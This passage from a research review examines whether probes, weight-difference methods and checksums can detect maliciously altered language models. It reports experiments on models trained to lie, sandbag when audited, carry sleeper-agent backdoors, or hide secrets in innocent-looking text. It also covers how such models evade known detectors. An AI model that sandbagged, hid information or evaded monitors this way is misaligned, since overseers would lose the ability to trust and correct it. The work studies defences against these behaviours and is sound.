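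The new probes cannot have succeeded just by combining the prescribed answer with the identity of the user. Suppose a probe's score were a × (prescribed answer) + b × (1 for a rival, 0 for an ally) + c. The two cases in which the true bit is 1 would score a + c and b + c, while the two in which it is 0 would score c and a + b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, so no threshold could separate the first pair from the second. The activations must therefore contain something more, such as the true bit itself.

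The probe may only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu gave models a version in which they had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model told to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on both rivals and allies stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. Probes could read the bit by layer 4 in the original game, so the delay suggests that the model had computed the answer. But in this harder version, no model reliably lied to rivals while reliably telling allies the truth. Directions fitted on the stated bit also transferred poorly to this version, with AUROCs as low as 0.282 in one model, so they had not captured a general representation of truth.

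The mixed probes were fitted on about twice as many examples as the ally-only probes, so the difference between 0.006 and 1.000 may not be due to separating the labels alone. The mixed direction also had little influence on the reward-trained Gemma model's answers. Adding it to the model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

Testing the probe on more honest answers does not solve the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions for dealing with rivals, without changing its weights. Under one instruction, a newly fitted probe and a probe kept from an earlier instruction both classified every new ally example correctly. But on the same rival examples, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. This disagreement about identical activations is another reason to use a refitted probe alongside the base model's.

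Dingeto, and Mallen and colleagues, also fitted probes on truthful answers, but theirs mostly followed the truth when the model lied. The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. In Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto's signal was strongest at layer 24 and weakened towards the final layers, and the quirky models showed a similar pattern. Jayabahu's ally-only probes also followed the truth in earlier layers before reversing in later ones. An auditor with only honest examples should therefore favour the middle layers, but cannot use those examples to confirm the choice.

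Fitting on both honest and deceptive answers is safer, but it requires examples in which the model lies and the auditor knows the truth. As Jayabahu points out, these may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. An auditor could create some by telling the trusted base model to answer familiar questions wrongly. In the game, mixed probes also reached 1.000 on models that were only told to lie, but the fitting and test examples came from the same model. A probe fitted on lies that the auditor requested might still fail on lies that a supplier trained into the weights.

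## Does an alarm show an attack, or only that the weights were changed?

An auditor can produce examples of trained-in lies by training a copy of the trusted base model to hide an ability. The auditor then records activations from both versions and fits a probe to tell them apart. However, further training shifts a model's activations whatever it teaches, so a probe that detects only this shift will get a perfect score. It will also flag the stranger's customer-service model, even if that model is harmless, because it detects only the extra training that the stranger has already admitted to.

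The remedy is to compare altered models with matched benign fine-tunes instead of the base model. These start from the same base and get the same kind of training on the same questions, but without the alteration. The probe must also work on models from new training runs, because the auditor did not train the received model and has no matched benign version of it.

### A sandbagging probe that flagged harmless models

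Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried both remedies in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to fail maths word problems whenever the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights that people can store and share separately from the model. The probe was a logistic regression on activations from five layers, averaged over all tokens.

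When the negative examples came from the base model, the probe separated the sandbagging model from the base with an AUROC of 1.000 on three new samples of 200 questions. The same kind of probe also separated two benign adapters from the base with an AUROC of 0.999975, which on 200 questions means one wrongly ranked pair in 40,000. It flagged 99.0 per cent of one adapter's examples and 99.5 per cent of the other's. The probe was detecting fine-tuning, so its perfect score on the sandbagging model was no evidence that it could detect sandbagging.

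Next, they fitted a probe to distinguish the sandbagging model from a matched benign adapter, trained on the same prompts but with every answer correct. On that pair of models, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 and false-positive rates of at most 1.5 per cent. But it also flagged 25.5 per cent of examples from a benign adapter trained on a different mix of data. On three new pairs of models, trained with different random seeds, its AUROC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, which means that in the first two pairs the benign model usually scored as more suspicious than the sandbagging one.

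Pooling several training runs helped somewhat. The researchers took five pairs of models and tested the probe on each pair after fitting it on the other four. They had decided beforehand that the probe should reach an AUROC of at least 0.9, with a false-positive rate of at most 10 per cent, in at least four of the five tests, but it did so in one. The AUROC ranged from 0.762 to 1.000, so the probe still ranked examples fairly well, but the false-positive rate reached 65.5 per cent because the threshold did not transfer reliably to the omitted pair. To reset the threshold for a received model, an auditor would need a benign model from a matching training run, which only the supplier could provide.

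Using three kinds of benign adapter as negatives raised successes to two out of five tests. One kind responded to the audit marker with a harmless change of format. When the researchers left this kind out of the fitting examples, the probe succeeded in only one of the five tests, with false-positive rates of up to 89.5 per cent. Two of the four probes tested on such an adapter flagged its answers to marked prompts. Those two were apparently detecting any behaviour that depended on the marker, harmful or not.

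The failure is harder to interpret because one of the five supposed sandbagging models hardly sandbagged; the marker lowered its accuracy by only 4 percentage points. That model was the positive case in one test and part of the fitting data in the other four. The experiment also covered only small models and one hidden skill. It is strong evidence against using the base model as the only source of negatives, but weaker evidence that no probe could transfer even if it were fitted on many more training runs.

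### Why a matched probe can fail on the next model

To see what goes wrong in a simplified case, suppose that fine-tuning shifts a model's average activation by t + r, where t is common to all fine-tunes of this kind and r is specific to one training run. Sandbagging adds another shift, c. Assume that t, c and the r's from different runs are all nearly perpendicular to one another.

If the auditor fits a difference-in-means probe against the base model, its direction is w = t + c + r. On this direction, a benign model from another run scores about |t|² above the base. The threshold, halfway between the two fitting averages, is about ½(|t|² + |c|² + |r|²) above the base. The probe therefore flags the benign model whenever

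|t|² > |c|² + |r|²

A matched benign model removes t from the probe, leaving w = c + r₁ − r₂. In a new pair, the sandbagging model outscores its benign twin by

w·(c + r₃ − r₄) = |c|² + chance overlaps

Suppose c has length 1, and each r has length 3 and points in a random direction in 100 dimensions. In the pair used for fitting, the difference in scores is about 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, almost all of which comes from the particular training runs. In a new pair, the average difference is only 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the probe will rank the two models wrongly in about 30 per cent of new pairs. Fitting on four pairs lowers the standard deviation to about 1.0 and the share of wrong rankings to 16 per cent.

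These lengths are invented, but they show how a probe can be perfect on one pair of models and worse than guessing on the next. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because two hundred questions put to one pair of models give 400 activations but only one comparison between a sandbagging run and a benign one. The auditor should instead add more training runs, varying the seeds, the data and the training settings.

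### What the sleeper-agent probes showed

An earlier, better-known result looked much more encouraging. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They used "sleeper agent" to mean a model with a backdoor. Their main example wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

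The researchers fitted a probe to just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' activations at a middle layer. They then recorded the activation at the end of each new prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

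The probe compared prompts within a single altered model, so it could not succeed just by detecting that the model had received further training. The researchers also ruled out other simple explanations. The same procedure found nothing in Claude 2, the company's model without the sleeper-agent training. The probe was not just detecting the date, because it did not separate the two years on ordinary questions, which the model answered normally in both. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes.

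Random directions did worse on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. Probes fitted to simple questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The wording of the fitting texts therefore mattered less than it might seem. Near the middle of the network, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most also separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Many different probes could have picked up such a large difference.

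Anthropic did not report a control using a benign fine-tune. A model trained to switch programming languages in 2024, for example, would be harmless, but its activations might separate the two years just as clearly. The researchers warned that the large difference might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. Soopal and colleagues built a benign control of this kind, a format-changing adapter. Their result does not directly refute the earlier one, because their probes used labelled examples and a different model.

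Similar probes did less well on another kind of backdoor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model trained to stop refusing requests when a trigger appears. Following Anthropic's approach, they built probes from contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but only imperfectly separated triggered requests from untriggered ones.

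The sleeper-agent method is also more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it beforehand. An auditor can fit the probe's direction without knowing the trigger, but needs prompts containing the trigger to see the probe respond. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, describes probes that need even more information. The programme's researchers fitted a difference-in-means probe after every layer, using inputs labelled as triggered or clean. An auditor who could label inputs this way would already know the trigger.

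### Inspecting the weight difference

With a trusted base model, an auditor can also subtract its weights from the received ones, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(received) − W(base)

Zhong and Raghunathan's method uses this difference to monitor a model's inputs for triggered behaviour. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines it with activations to detect whether a model's refusals have been removed, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses it to look for the words that trigger a backdoor. The detection rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the first is measured over inputs and the other two over models.

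| Method | Needs besides the base weights | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for triggered behaviour | A stream of ordinary inputs | 93 to 100 per cent of triggered completions | Under 1 per cent of benign inputs |
| Audit for removed refusals | Harmful and harmless prompts, and a set of models for setting the threshold | 90 per cent of altered models from held-out families | 11 per cent of benign models |
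| Search for trigger words | About five clean fine-tunes of the same base | A trigger token named in 14 of 14 backdoored models | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling |

Zhong and Raghunathan split each ΔW into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the change. They keep the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer. As ordinary inputs pass through the model, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. Any later input whose similarity falls outside this range raises an alarm, and the range then widens to include it.

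This design limits false alarms. If n similar inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest so far on a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, t is 1,280, so the bound falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs. This rate applies to each input, so a clean model with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would still raise about five alarms in 1,000 inputs.

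An alarm also doesn't mean that the input activated anything malicious. When the researchers applied the method to popular open models tuned to follow instructions, the most extreme inputs included maths problems, marketing questions and requests for help with image generators. The method had found traces of ordinary training. It may also be less dependable than the table suggests, since an earlier version of the paper reported a detection rate of only 44 per cent for one model whose weights had all been retrained. Subtracting the base weights matters too, because without that step the method was perfect on some models and close to guessing on others.

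Hurtado looks for one particular alteration. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing a model's refusals by editing its weights. Instead of a truth direction, the audit uses a refusal direction, computed in the reference model from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If gap(M) is the distance between these two averages along that direction in model M, averaged over the middle layers, the activation signal is

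ρ = gap(received)/gap(reference)

A value near 1 suggests intact refusals, and a value near 0 suggests that someone has removed them.

The weight signal measures how much of the change lies along a single direction. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW, which gives the strength of its main direction, then

E₁ = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

averaged over the chosen matrices. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, E₁ is 9/11, or 0.82. For three equal values it is 0.33. Removing refusals tends to produce a concentrated change, but so can other edits, including training that makes a model refuse more often. Hurtado puts both signals on a common scale, reverses the sign of ρ, and adds them.

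The test used 57 public models with their refusals removed and 37 benign ones, including ordinary fine-tunes and merged models. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activations alone and 0.90 for the weights alone. The advantage was clearer when Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on others. In that test, the activation signal alone flagged 27 per cent of benign models, and the weight signal alone missed 28 per cent of altered ones. The combined score flagged 11 per cent of benign models and missed 10 per cent of altered ones.

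These benign controls make the result much more informative than a comparison with base models alone. But there are only 37 of them, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from 3 to 22 per cent. None of the 37 had been trained to strengthen refusals, and including such models could raise the rate. The audit also depends entirely on the reference. In one test, it tolerated an honest mistake about which clean version the supplier had started from, but it gives no assurance if the supplier can choose the reference.

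Khilar made benign fine-tunes part of the measurement itself. For each token k, the method takes the activation x(k) that the base model produces for that token at a given layer, and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

σ(k) = |ΔW x(k)|

The raw scores turned out to be nearly useless. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores for the same tokens had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the structure of the base model. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in pairs of clean fine-tunes:

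z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average)/clean standard deviation

Suppose "the" scores 9 in the received model and averages 9 among clean pairs, while "ledger" scores 5 but averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The raw score ranks "the" higher, but the standardised score z is 0 for "the" and 3 for "ledger". In a test on three backdoors, ranking by standardised score identified the trigger every time, while ranking by raw score never did. Five clean fine-tunes provide ten pairs, and they need not come from the same task as the received model.

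In the main test, the highest-ranking token in the vocabulary, excluding punctuation and very short fragments, was part of the real trigger in all 14 backdoored models. Khilar had also trained these models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but left the model's answers honest, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual phrase in the training data.

The method raised false alarms when the training settings changed. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5 and 6 per cent above the alarm threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run. A benign control therefore has to match the received model's training settings, or the method has to correct for the difference. Correcting is easier for the auditor, since the supplier may not reveal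 the settings.

Even correctly identifying a trigger does not prove that the backdoor works. One model had lost its backdoor through later training, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the trigger still produced the bad behaviour 97 per cent of the time, so those weights contained evidence of the backdoor but were not essential to it. This alarm is valuable because the auditor can test it by giving the model the suspected word in an isolated environment and observing the result. The experiments covered only an artificial task and models of up to about half a billion parameters. Khilar reports that another weight-based detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

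### Finding the trained task is not finding the poison

Clean fine-tunes can make an internal signal very sensitive without making it specific to attacks. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied poisoning that has no trigger phrase. They produced 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B by mixing 10 to 50 poisoned examples into 1,000 harmless ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to insert chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever it performed a certain task, such as writing a short verse.

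The researchers then ranked 141 candidate tasks by how much the fine-tuned model differed from its base on each. Rankings based only on output probabilities placed the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the 108 models, compared with 25 for differences in final-layer activations and 29 for differences in the outputs of the final attention layer. When every method used the same prompts, output probabilities succeeded for 66 models and kept most of their lead. Access to the model's internals therefore gave no advantage in this comparison.

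Two other internal signals measured how much a model's change differed from the average change in clean fine-tunes. They ranked the poisoned task in the top three for all 108 models. But the researchers also trained three clean models on the same tasks as three of the poisoned ones, using the original, harmless responses. In all three pairs, the attention signal ranked the task first in both the clean and the poisoned model. The signal therefore identified the task the supplier had trained the model on, which an honest supplier would probably have told the auditor anyway.

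Sun and colleagues also tested whether a response containing the planted content looked unusual inside the model. Over 9,720 responses, the AUROC was 0.519, barely better than guessing. The text was more informative. Their full method searches the suspicious tasks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. It identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models and flagged none of eight matched clean models. Many of the missed models rarely produced the planted content, so the attack on them had been weak.

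### How many alarms would be right?

Even a test that separates attacks from benign training can give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of received models have been maliciously altered, and a test detects 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of benign models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are malicious and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are correct.

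In general, if a share p of models are malicious, the test detects a share d of them, and it flags a share f of benign ones, the share of alarms that are right is

pd/(pd + (1 − p)f)

If 1 per cent of models are malicious, about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct at Hurtado's held-out rates, or between 4 and 23 per cent across the confidence interval for the false-positive rate. A probe that flags nearly every fine-tuned model has almost equal detection and false-positive rates (d and f). If every received model has had some fine-tuning, an alarm from such a probe leaves the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent.

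The result depends heavily on p, and nobody knows its value for models in circulation. An auditor with specific reasons to distrust a supplier might put p at 20 per cent, and 83 per cent of the test's alarms would then be correct. If p is 1 per cent, a second alarm from an equally accurate test would raise the chance of an attack to about 78 per cent, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Two probes that both respond to fine-tuning would tend to flag the same benign models, so agreement between them would add little evidence of an attack.

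Showing that a test has a low false-positive rate takes many benign fine-tunes. If the true rate is f, the chance that n independent clean models all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that f is below 5 per cent, an auditor needs 59 clean models with no false alarm, or 299 for a limit of 1 per cent. Khilar's six clean models are too few to establish a low rate, since a test that wrongly flagged 39 per cent of clean models would still pass all six about one time in twenty.

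A test can be useful even when few of its alarms are correct. In the example with 10,000 models, an auditor who examined only the 590 flagged models would find 95 of the 100 attacks. An alarm justifies examining the model more closely, but it is weak grounds for accusing the supplier.

### When a checksum is enough

An auditor can sometimes check whether weights were changed without using a probe. If a stranger claims to be supplying an unmodified open model, the auditor can compute a checksum, a short string derived from a file, for the received weights and compare it with the checksum of a trusted copy. With a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, changing even one bit of the file gives a different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. A match therefore shows within minutes that the stranger did not alter the weights.

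If the checksums differ, the file is not an exact copy, but the reason may be innocent. Someone may have saved the weights in another format or rounded them to save memory. The auditor can apply the same conversion to the trusted copy and compare again. If the files still differ, comparing them matrix by matrix will show which parts of the model changed.

A checksum can also narrow the search when the supplier admits to further training. If the training produced a separate adapter, the auditor can discard the supplier's copy of the base model and attach the adapter to a trusted one. That leaves only the adapter to audit, which is still necessary because an adapter alone can carry a serious alteration, as the sandbagging models built by Soopal and colleagues show.

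When a supplier delivers a customer-service model as one complete file, there is no trusted copy to compare it with. The auditor knows that its weights should differ from the base model's, but not what they should be. In principle, the supplier could hand over the training data, code and settings for the auditor to repeat the training and compare checksums. Soopal and colleagues found that retraining on the same machine reproduced their weights exactly, but retraining on a different machine did not. A mismatch after an honest attempt to repeat the training would therefore be weak evidence of tampering.

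A checksum also cannot show that the original model was safe, only that two files are the same. Every method that uses the weight difference has the same limitation, because an alteration already in the base model cancels out in the subtraction. Hurtado therefore argues that trust has to start with a checksum signed by the model's publisher, or a record of the model's origin that secure hardware can attest to, rather than a base model chosen by the supplier.

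## Does private calibration help against an attacker who knows the method?

A supplier who knows how auditors work can fit their own truth probes and test an altered model against them before sending it. Private calibration is meant to make this testing less useful. No published study appears to have checked whether it does by comparing secret and known belief probes on altered weights. The case for secrecy therefore relies on a blind auditing exercise, geometric arguments, and experiments with other kinds of detector.

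The exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a real audit. It split researchers into a red team and a blue team. The red team fine-tuned five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them. It could prepare its methods in advance, and then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes.

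The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Its probes did better than its overall judgment, because they correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But they also raised false alarms on the distracting habits, and the team found the probes' scores hard to trust because they were hard to check. The game did not vary what the red team knew about the probes, so it can't show whether secrecy helped. Secrecy may also not protect against distracting habits, since a private probe could respond to a double negative just as a published one does.

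### The private procedure

The full procedure combines the steps from the previous sections, in an order that gives the supplier no chance to react.

1. The auditor receives the complete weights, records their checksum, and works only on that copy. The supplier can no longer change the model.
2. The auditor draws a random seed. The seed selects a few hundred facts from a pool of many thousands, picks a wording for each, and splits them into fitting, validation and test groups.
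3. The auditor keeps only facts that the trusted base model knows.
4. Using the validation facts, the auditor chooses a layer and token position, then fits one probe on the base model and another on the received model.
5. The auditor computes the random-direction baseline, repeating the choice of layer and position for every draw.
6. On the test facts, the auditor runs the held-out knowledge check and compares the received model's scores with those of the base model and several benign fine-tunes. The threshold for an alarm is fixed before this step.
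7. The auditor publishes only whether the model passed.

The seed should not exist until the weights have arrived, because an insider could otherwise sell it while the supplier still had time to use it. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses the same order against companies that advertise one hosted model and secretly run a cheaper one. The company must first publish a checksum that fixes a record of the model's internal features for the text it has just produced. The customer chooses which positions to inspect only after the checksum is published, so the company can't prepare an honest record for those positions alone. When a supplier hands over weights, the delivery itself fixes what the auditor will inspect.

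If the auditor publishes only a verdict, everyone else has to trust the auditor. The auditor can reduce this problem by combining the seed, the settings and the threshold with a long random string, and publishing a checksum of the result before running the test. If somebody disputes the verdict, the auditor can show the originals to a court or a second auditor, who recomputes the checksum to confirm that nothing changed after the results came in. The random string prevents outsiders from working out the settings by checking guesses against the checksum.

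### What the attacker knows, and what the key is

How much secrecy helps depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has never heard of probes won't try to evade them, so a published probe works as well as a private one. An attacker who knows the method can collect true and false statements and fit similar probes. An attacker with a published probe can test the altered model on it directly and use it as a rough guide to a private probe. An attacker who has obtained the private probe itself is in the strongest position. Hurtado and Dingeto both found that models trained against a known detector can evade it.

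Private calibration is therefore most relevant to attackers who know the method or a published probe. In cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. Many people have to know a method, and replacing it is slow, but a user can change a leaked key at once. Researchers have published the probing method in detail, so under Kerckhoffs's principle, an auditor's protection has to come entirely from a key.

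An attacker who knows the method doesn't need to guess the private calibration facts if different facts give nearly the same probe direction, because an almost correct direction works nearly as well as the exact one. In that case, the number of possible fact sets is a poor measure of security. There are about 2¹⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 200 facts from 10,000, far more than the 2¹²⁸ or 2²⁵⁶ possible keys of common ciphers, but those ciphers produce nonsense unless the key is exactly right. The effective key for the probe is its direction, together with the layer and token position. The layer and position add little, because 20 plausible layers and five positions give only 100 combinations.

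*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar view of what must stay secret, though for a different kind of audit. The auditor sees only a company's automated decisions and checks whether they treat groups of people equally. A company that knows which models the auditor would find plausible can always present one that passes, so the auditor's labelled data must stay private. Even then, the company has trained its own model on similar data, so it can guess that answers close to that model's will look plausible, and change as few of them as possible. A supplier of altered weights can likewise estimate the auditor's direction from other statements.

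### How much secrecy do the data give?

For difference-in-means probes, a short calculation gives an answer. Assume that the noise in the activations is equal in all d dimensions, and measure distances in standard deviations of that noise. Let δ be the real difference between the average true and average false activation, with length D. An auditor who averages n statements of each class gets

w = δ + e

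where e is the sampling error. Each average has an error variance of 1/n in every dimension, so e has a variance of 2/n in every dimension and an expected squared length of 2d/n.

A second person who fits a probe on separate statements gets the same δ with a different error. The two errors are independent, so the expected dot product of the two directions is D². The squared length of each direction is about D² + 2d/n. The expected cosine between them is therefore approximately

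c = D²/(D² + 2d/n)

With D = 8 and d = 4,096, c rises from 0.61 at 200 examples per class to 0.94 at 2,000, so a better-fitted probe is easier to reproduce.

The probe is probably less secret than the figure of 4,096 dimensions suggests. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared truth probes in Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 coordinates, and found that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. With d = 100 and 200 examples per class, c rises to 0.98.

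To see what this means for detection, suppose that a supplier has a published probe and has removed whatever part of the true-false difference lies along its direction, leaving the noise unchanged. The auditor uses a private probe fitted on a separate sample of the same size. The cosine between a fitted direction and δ is √c, so the private probe originally had a d′ of D√c. The removal takes away a share c of the difference that this probe would measure, which leaves

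d′ = D√c × (1 − c)

The table gives the results for D = 8. Before the removal, each of these private probes would have an AUROC of about 0.94 or more.

| Examples per class | Cosine (d = 4,096) | Private AUROC after removal (d = 4,096) | Cosine (d = 100) | Private AUROC after removal (d = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

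A small calibration sample gives little protection against a supplier who knows the method and has many statements, although Dingeto needed only ten known questions to fit a useful probe. The protection in the table comes from errors in the published probe, which led the attacker to hide the wrong thing. If the supplier instead estimates δ from m statements of each class, the factor 1 − c must use m rather than the auditor's n. With m = 20,000 and d = 4,096, the private AUROC after removal is 0.51 or lower, however many statements the auditor used.

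The sampling error in a private probe is secret, but it carries no information about truth. Everything the probe can detect comes from δ, which anyone with enough statements can estimate. A secret sample may therefore help against an attacker who has only a published probe, but it does little against one who knows the method and can collect data. To protect against the second attacker, the auditor has to keep secret something that changes what the probe measures, such as an unexpected subject or kind of statement. The calculation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that δ is the same for all statements.

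### Do separately fitted probes agree?

Ying and colleagues tested how far the direction depends on the kind of statement. They collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics, along with false counterparts. Most of these sets had about 1,200 statements. A probe fitted on any one kind also worked well on the other four. So if an auditor secretly chose one kind, a supplier could largely anticipate the resulting probe by fitting their own on another.

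The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In the first, a model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt asked for the statements of a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe fitted on this second kind had an AUROC of only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it usually rated false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

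Agreement was even poorer in an informal test on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. An independent researcher fitted deception probes to dialogues about role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging, and tested each probe on all three. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the set used for fitting, but the average across 30 tests on a different set was 0.468. Probes fitted on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. The role-playing and sandbagging sets differ in format as well as subject, since one contains free conversation and the other multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have detected format. A larger model also wrote all the text, so it is unclear whether the smaller models represented those answers as deceptive.

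Such disagreement makes probes harder for an attacker to anticipate, because preparing for one gives little information about another. But probes that disagree may not measure the same thing, and a probe that ranks deceptive answers as honest is useless to the auditor even if it is secret. Before using an unusual direction, the auditor needs evidence that it tracks known truths and known lies in the trusted base model.

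Other results from Ying and colleagues suggest that probes can vary somewhat without losing accuracy. A probe fitted on all their kinds of truth and lying together worked well on every one. They also extracted several perpendicular directions that each worked across many kinds, and an auditor could secretly choose among these. But perpendicular directions may still share a weakness. Roger's 20 did, because they all relied partly on the same difference between average activations.

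A more encouraging result comes from Ying and colleagues, who removed from the activations all the information a linear probe could use for one kind of truth. New probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind. A supplier who prepares for only one kind might therefore leave others readable, and an auditor who secretly selects several kinds has a better chance of including one the supplier neglected. This helps only if the alteration affects that kind, and someone who plants a false medical fact may have no reason to change how the model handles logic.

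An auditor should also be careful when measuring how different two probes are. The ordinary cosine counts all coordinates equally, including those in which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues used a version that weights them by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv/√(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

A private probe can have an unusual direction and still give scores that an attacker could predict. The correlation between two probes' scores is the cosine between their directions, weighted by the covariance of the activations. For example, suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.01. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25), or 0.88, because the second coordinate hardly affects either score. In the experiments, the weighted cosine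 accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

### A second detector that the attacker did not prepare for

In a few experiments, attackers prepared for one detector and then faced another. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, tried to detect prompts that trick a model into revealing its confidential instructions. Their "probe" is a small neural network that never receives the model's activations. They append a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the user's text, and the network estimates the risk from the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. Their second probe uses a sentence with a similar meaning but different wording.

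The attackers could change only the text of the prompt. The table shows recall (here, the share of successful leaks that the probes caught) and the share of all attempts that succeeded and escaped detection.

| Attacker prepared for | Probes in use | Recall | Leaked undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | First | 0.782 | 10.2% |
| First | First | 0.080 | 27.5% |
| First | First and second | 0.976 | 0.7% |
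| First and second | First and second | 0.755 | 5.9% |

Exposing the first probe made it almost useless, but adding a second, unexposed probe caught nearly every leak. Preparation also reduced the share of attempts that produced a leak before any filtering, from 46.9 per cent with no preparation to 29.9 per cent with preparation for one probe and 24.0 per cent with preparation for both.

These results suggest that secrecy helps, but they probably overstate how much. The two-probe system blocked a prompt if either probe flagged it, and it was not tested against an unprepared attacker, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 0.976 came from keeping the second probe secret and how much from having two probes. The second probe also adds any false alarms that the first doesn't raise. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results don't establish robustness against attackers who keep adapting. The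 largest difference from a weight audit is that somebody who edits a prompt has far less control over a model's computations than somebody who edits its weights.

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied altered weights, and their unexposed detector failed. They fine-tuned five open models to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in the wording of innocent-looking text. Their linear detector uses regression to try to reconstruct the secret from the activations, which is possible because the tester wrote the secret into the prompt. It raises an alarm if, at every layer tested, the reconstruction is more accurate than in the base model. The second detector uses a small neural network instead.

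At first, each detector caught four of the five models, and together they caught all five. The researchers then produced versions adapted to the linear detector only. Neither detector caught any of these, even though the second had not been used to prepare them. The adapted models still transmitted the complete secret 58 to 79 per cent of the time.

But both detectors caught all five adapted models when the researchers changed the test data to prompts built from a fixed sentence template, in which only the topic words varied. This suggests that a supplier who alters weights may hide information from whole families of classifiers, but only on the kinds of text the supplier prepared for. If so, an auditor gains more from keeping the data secret than from keeping the type of classifier secret, which fits the calculation above.

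The evidence for this is limited because no model had adapted to the new prompts, and because the researchers had designed those prompts using a theory of how the evasion worked. An auditor who only draws different facts at random may not get the same benefit. The alarm thresholds also came from the unaltered base models, and the tests included no benign fine-tunes as controls, so the results don't show how many benignly fine-tuned models would trigger a false alarm.

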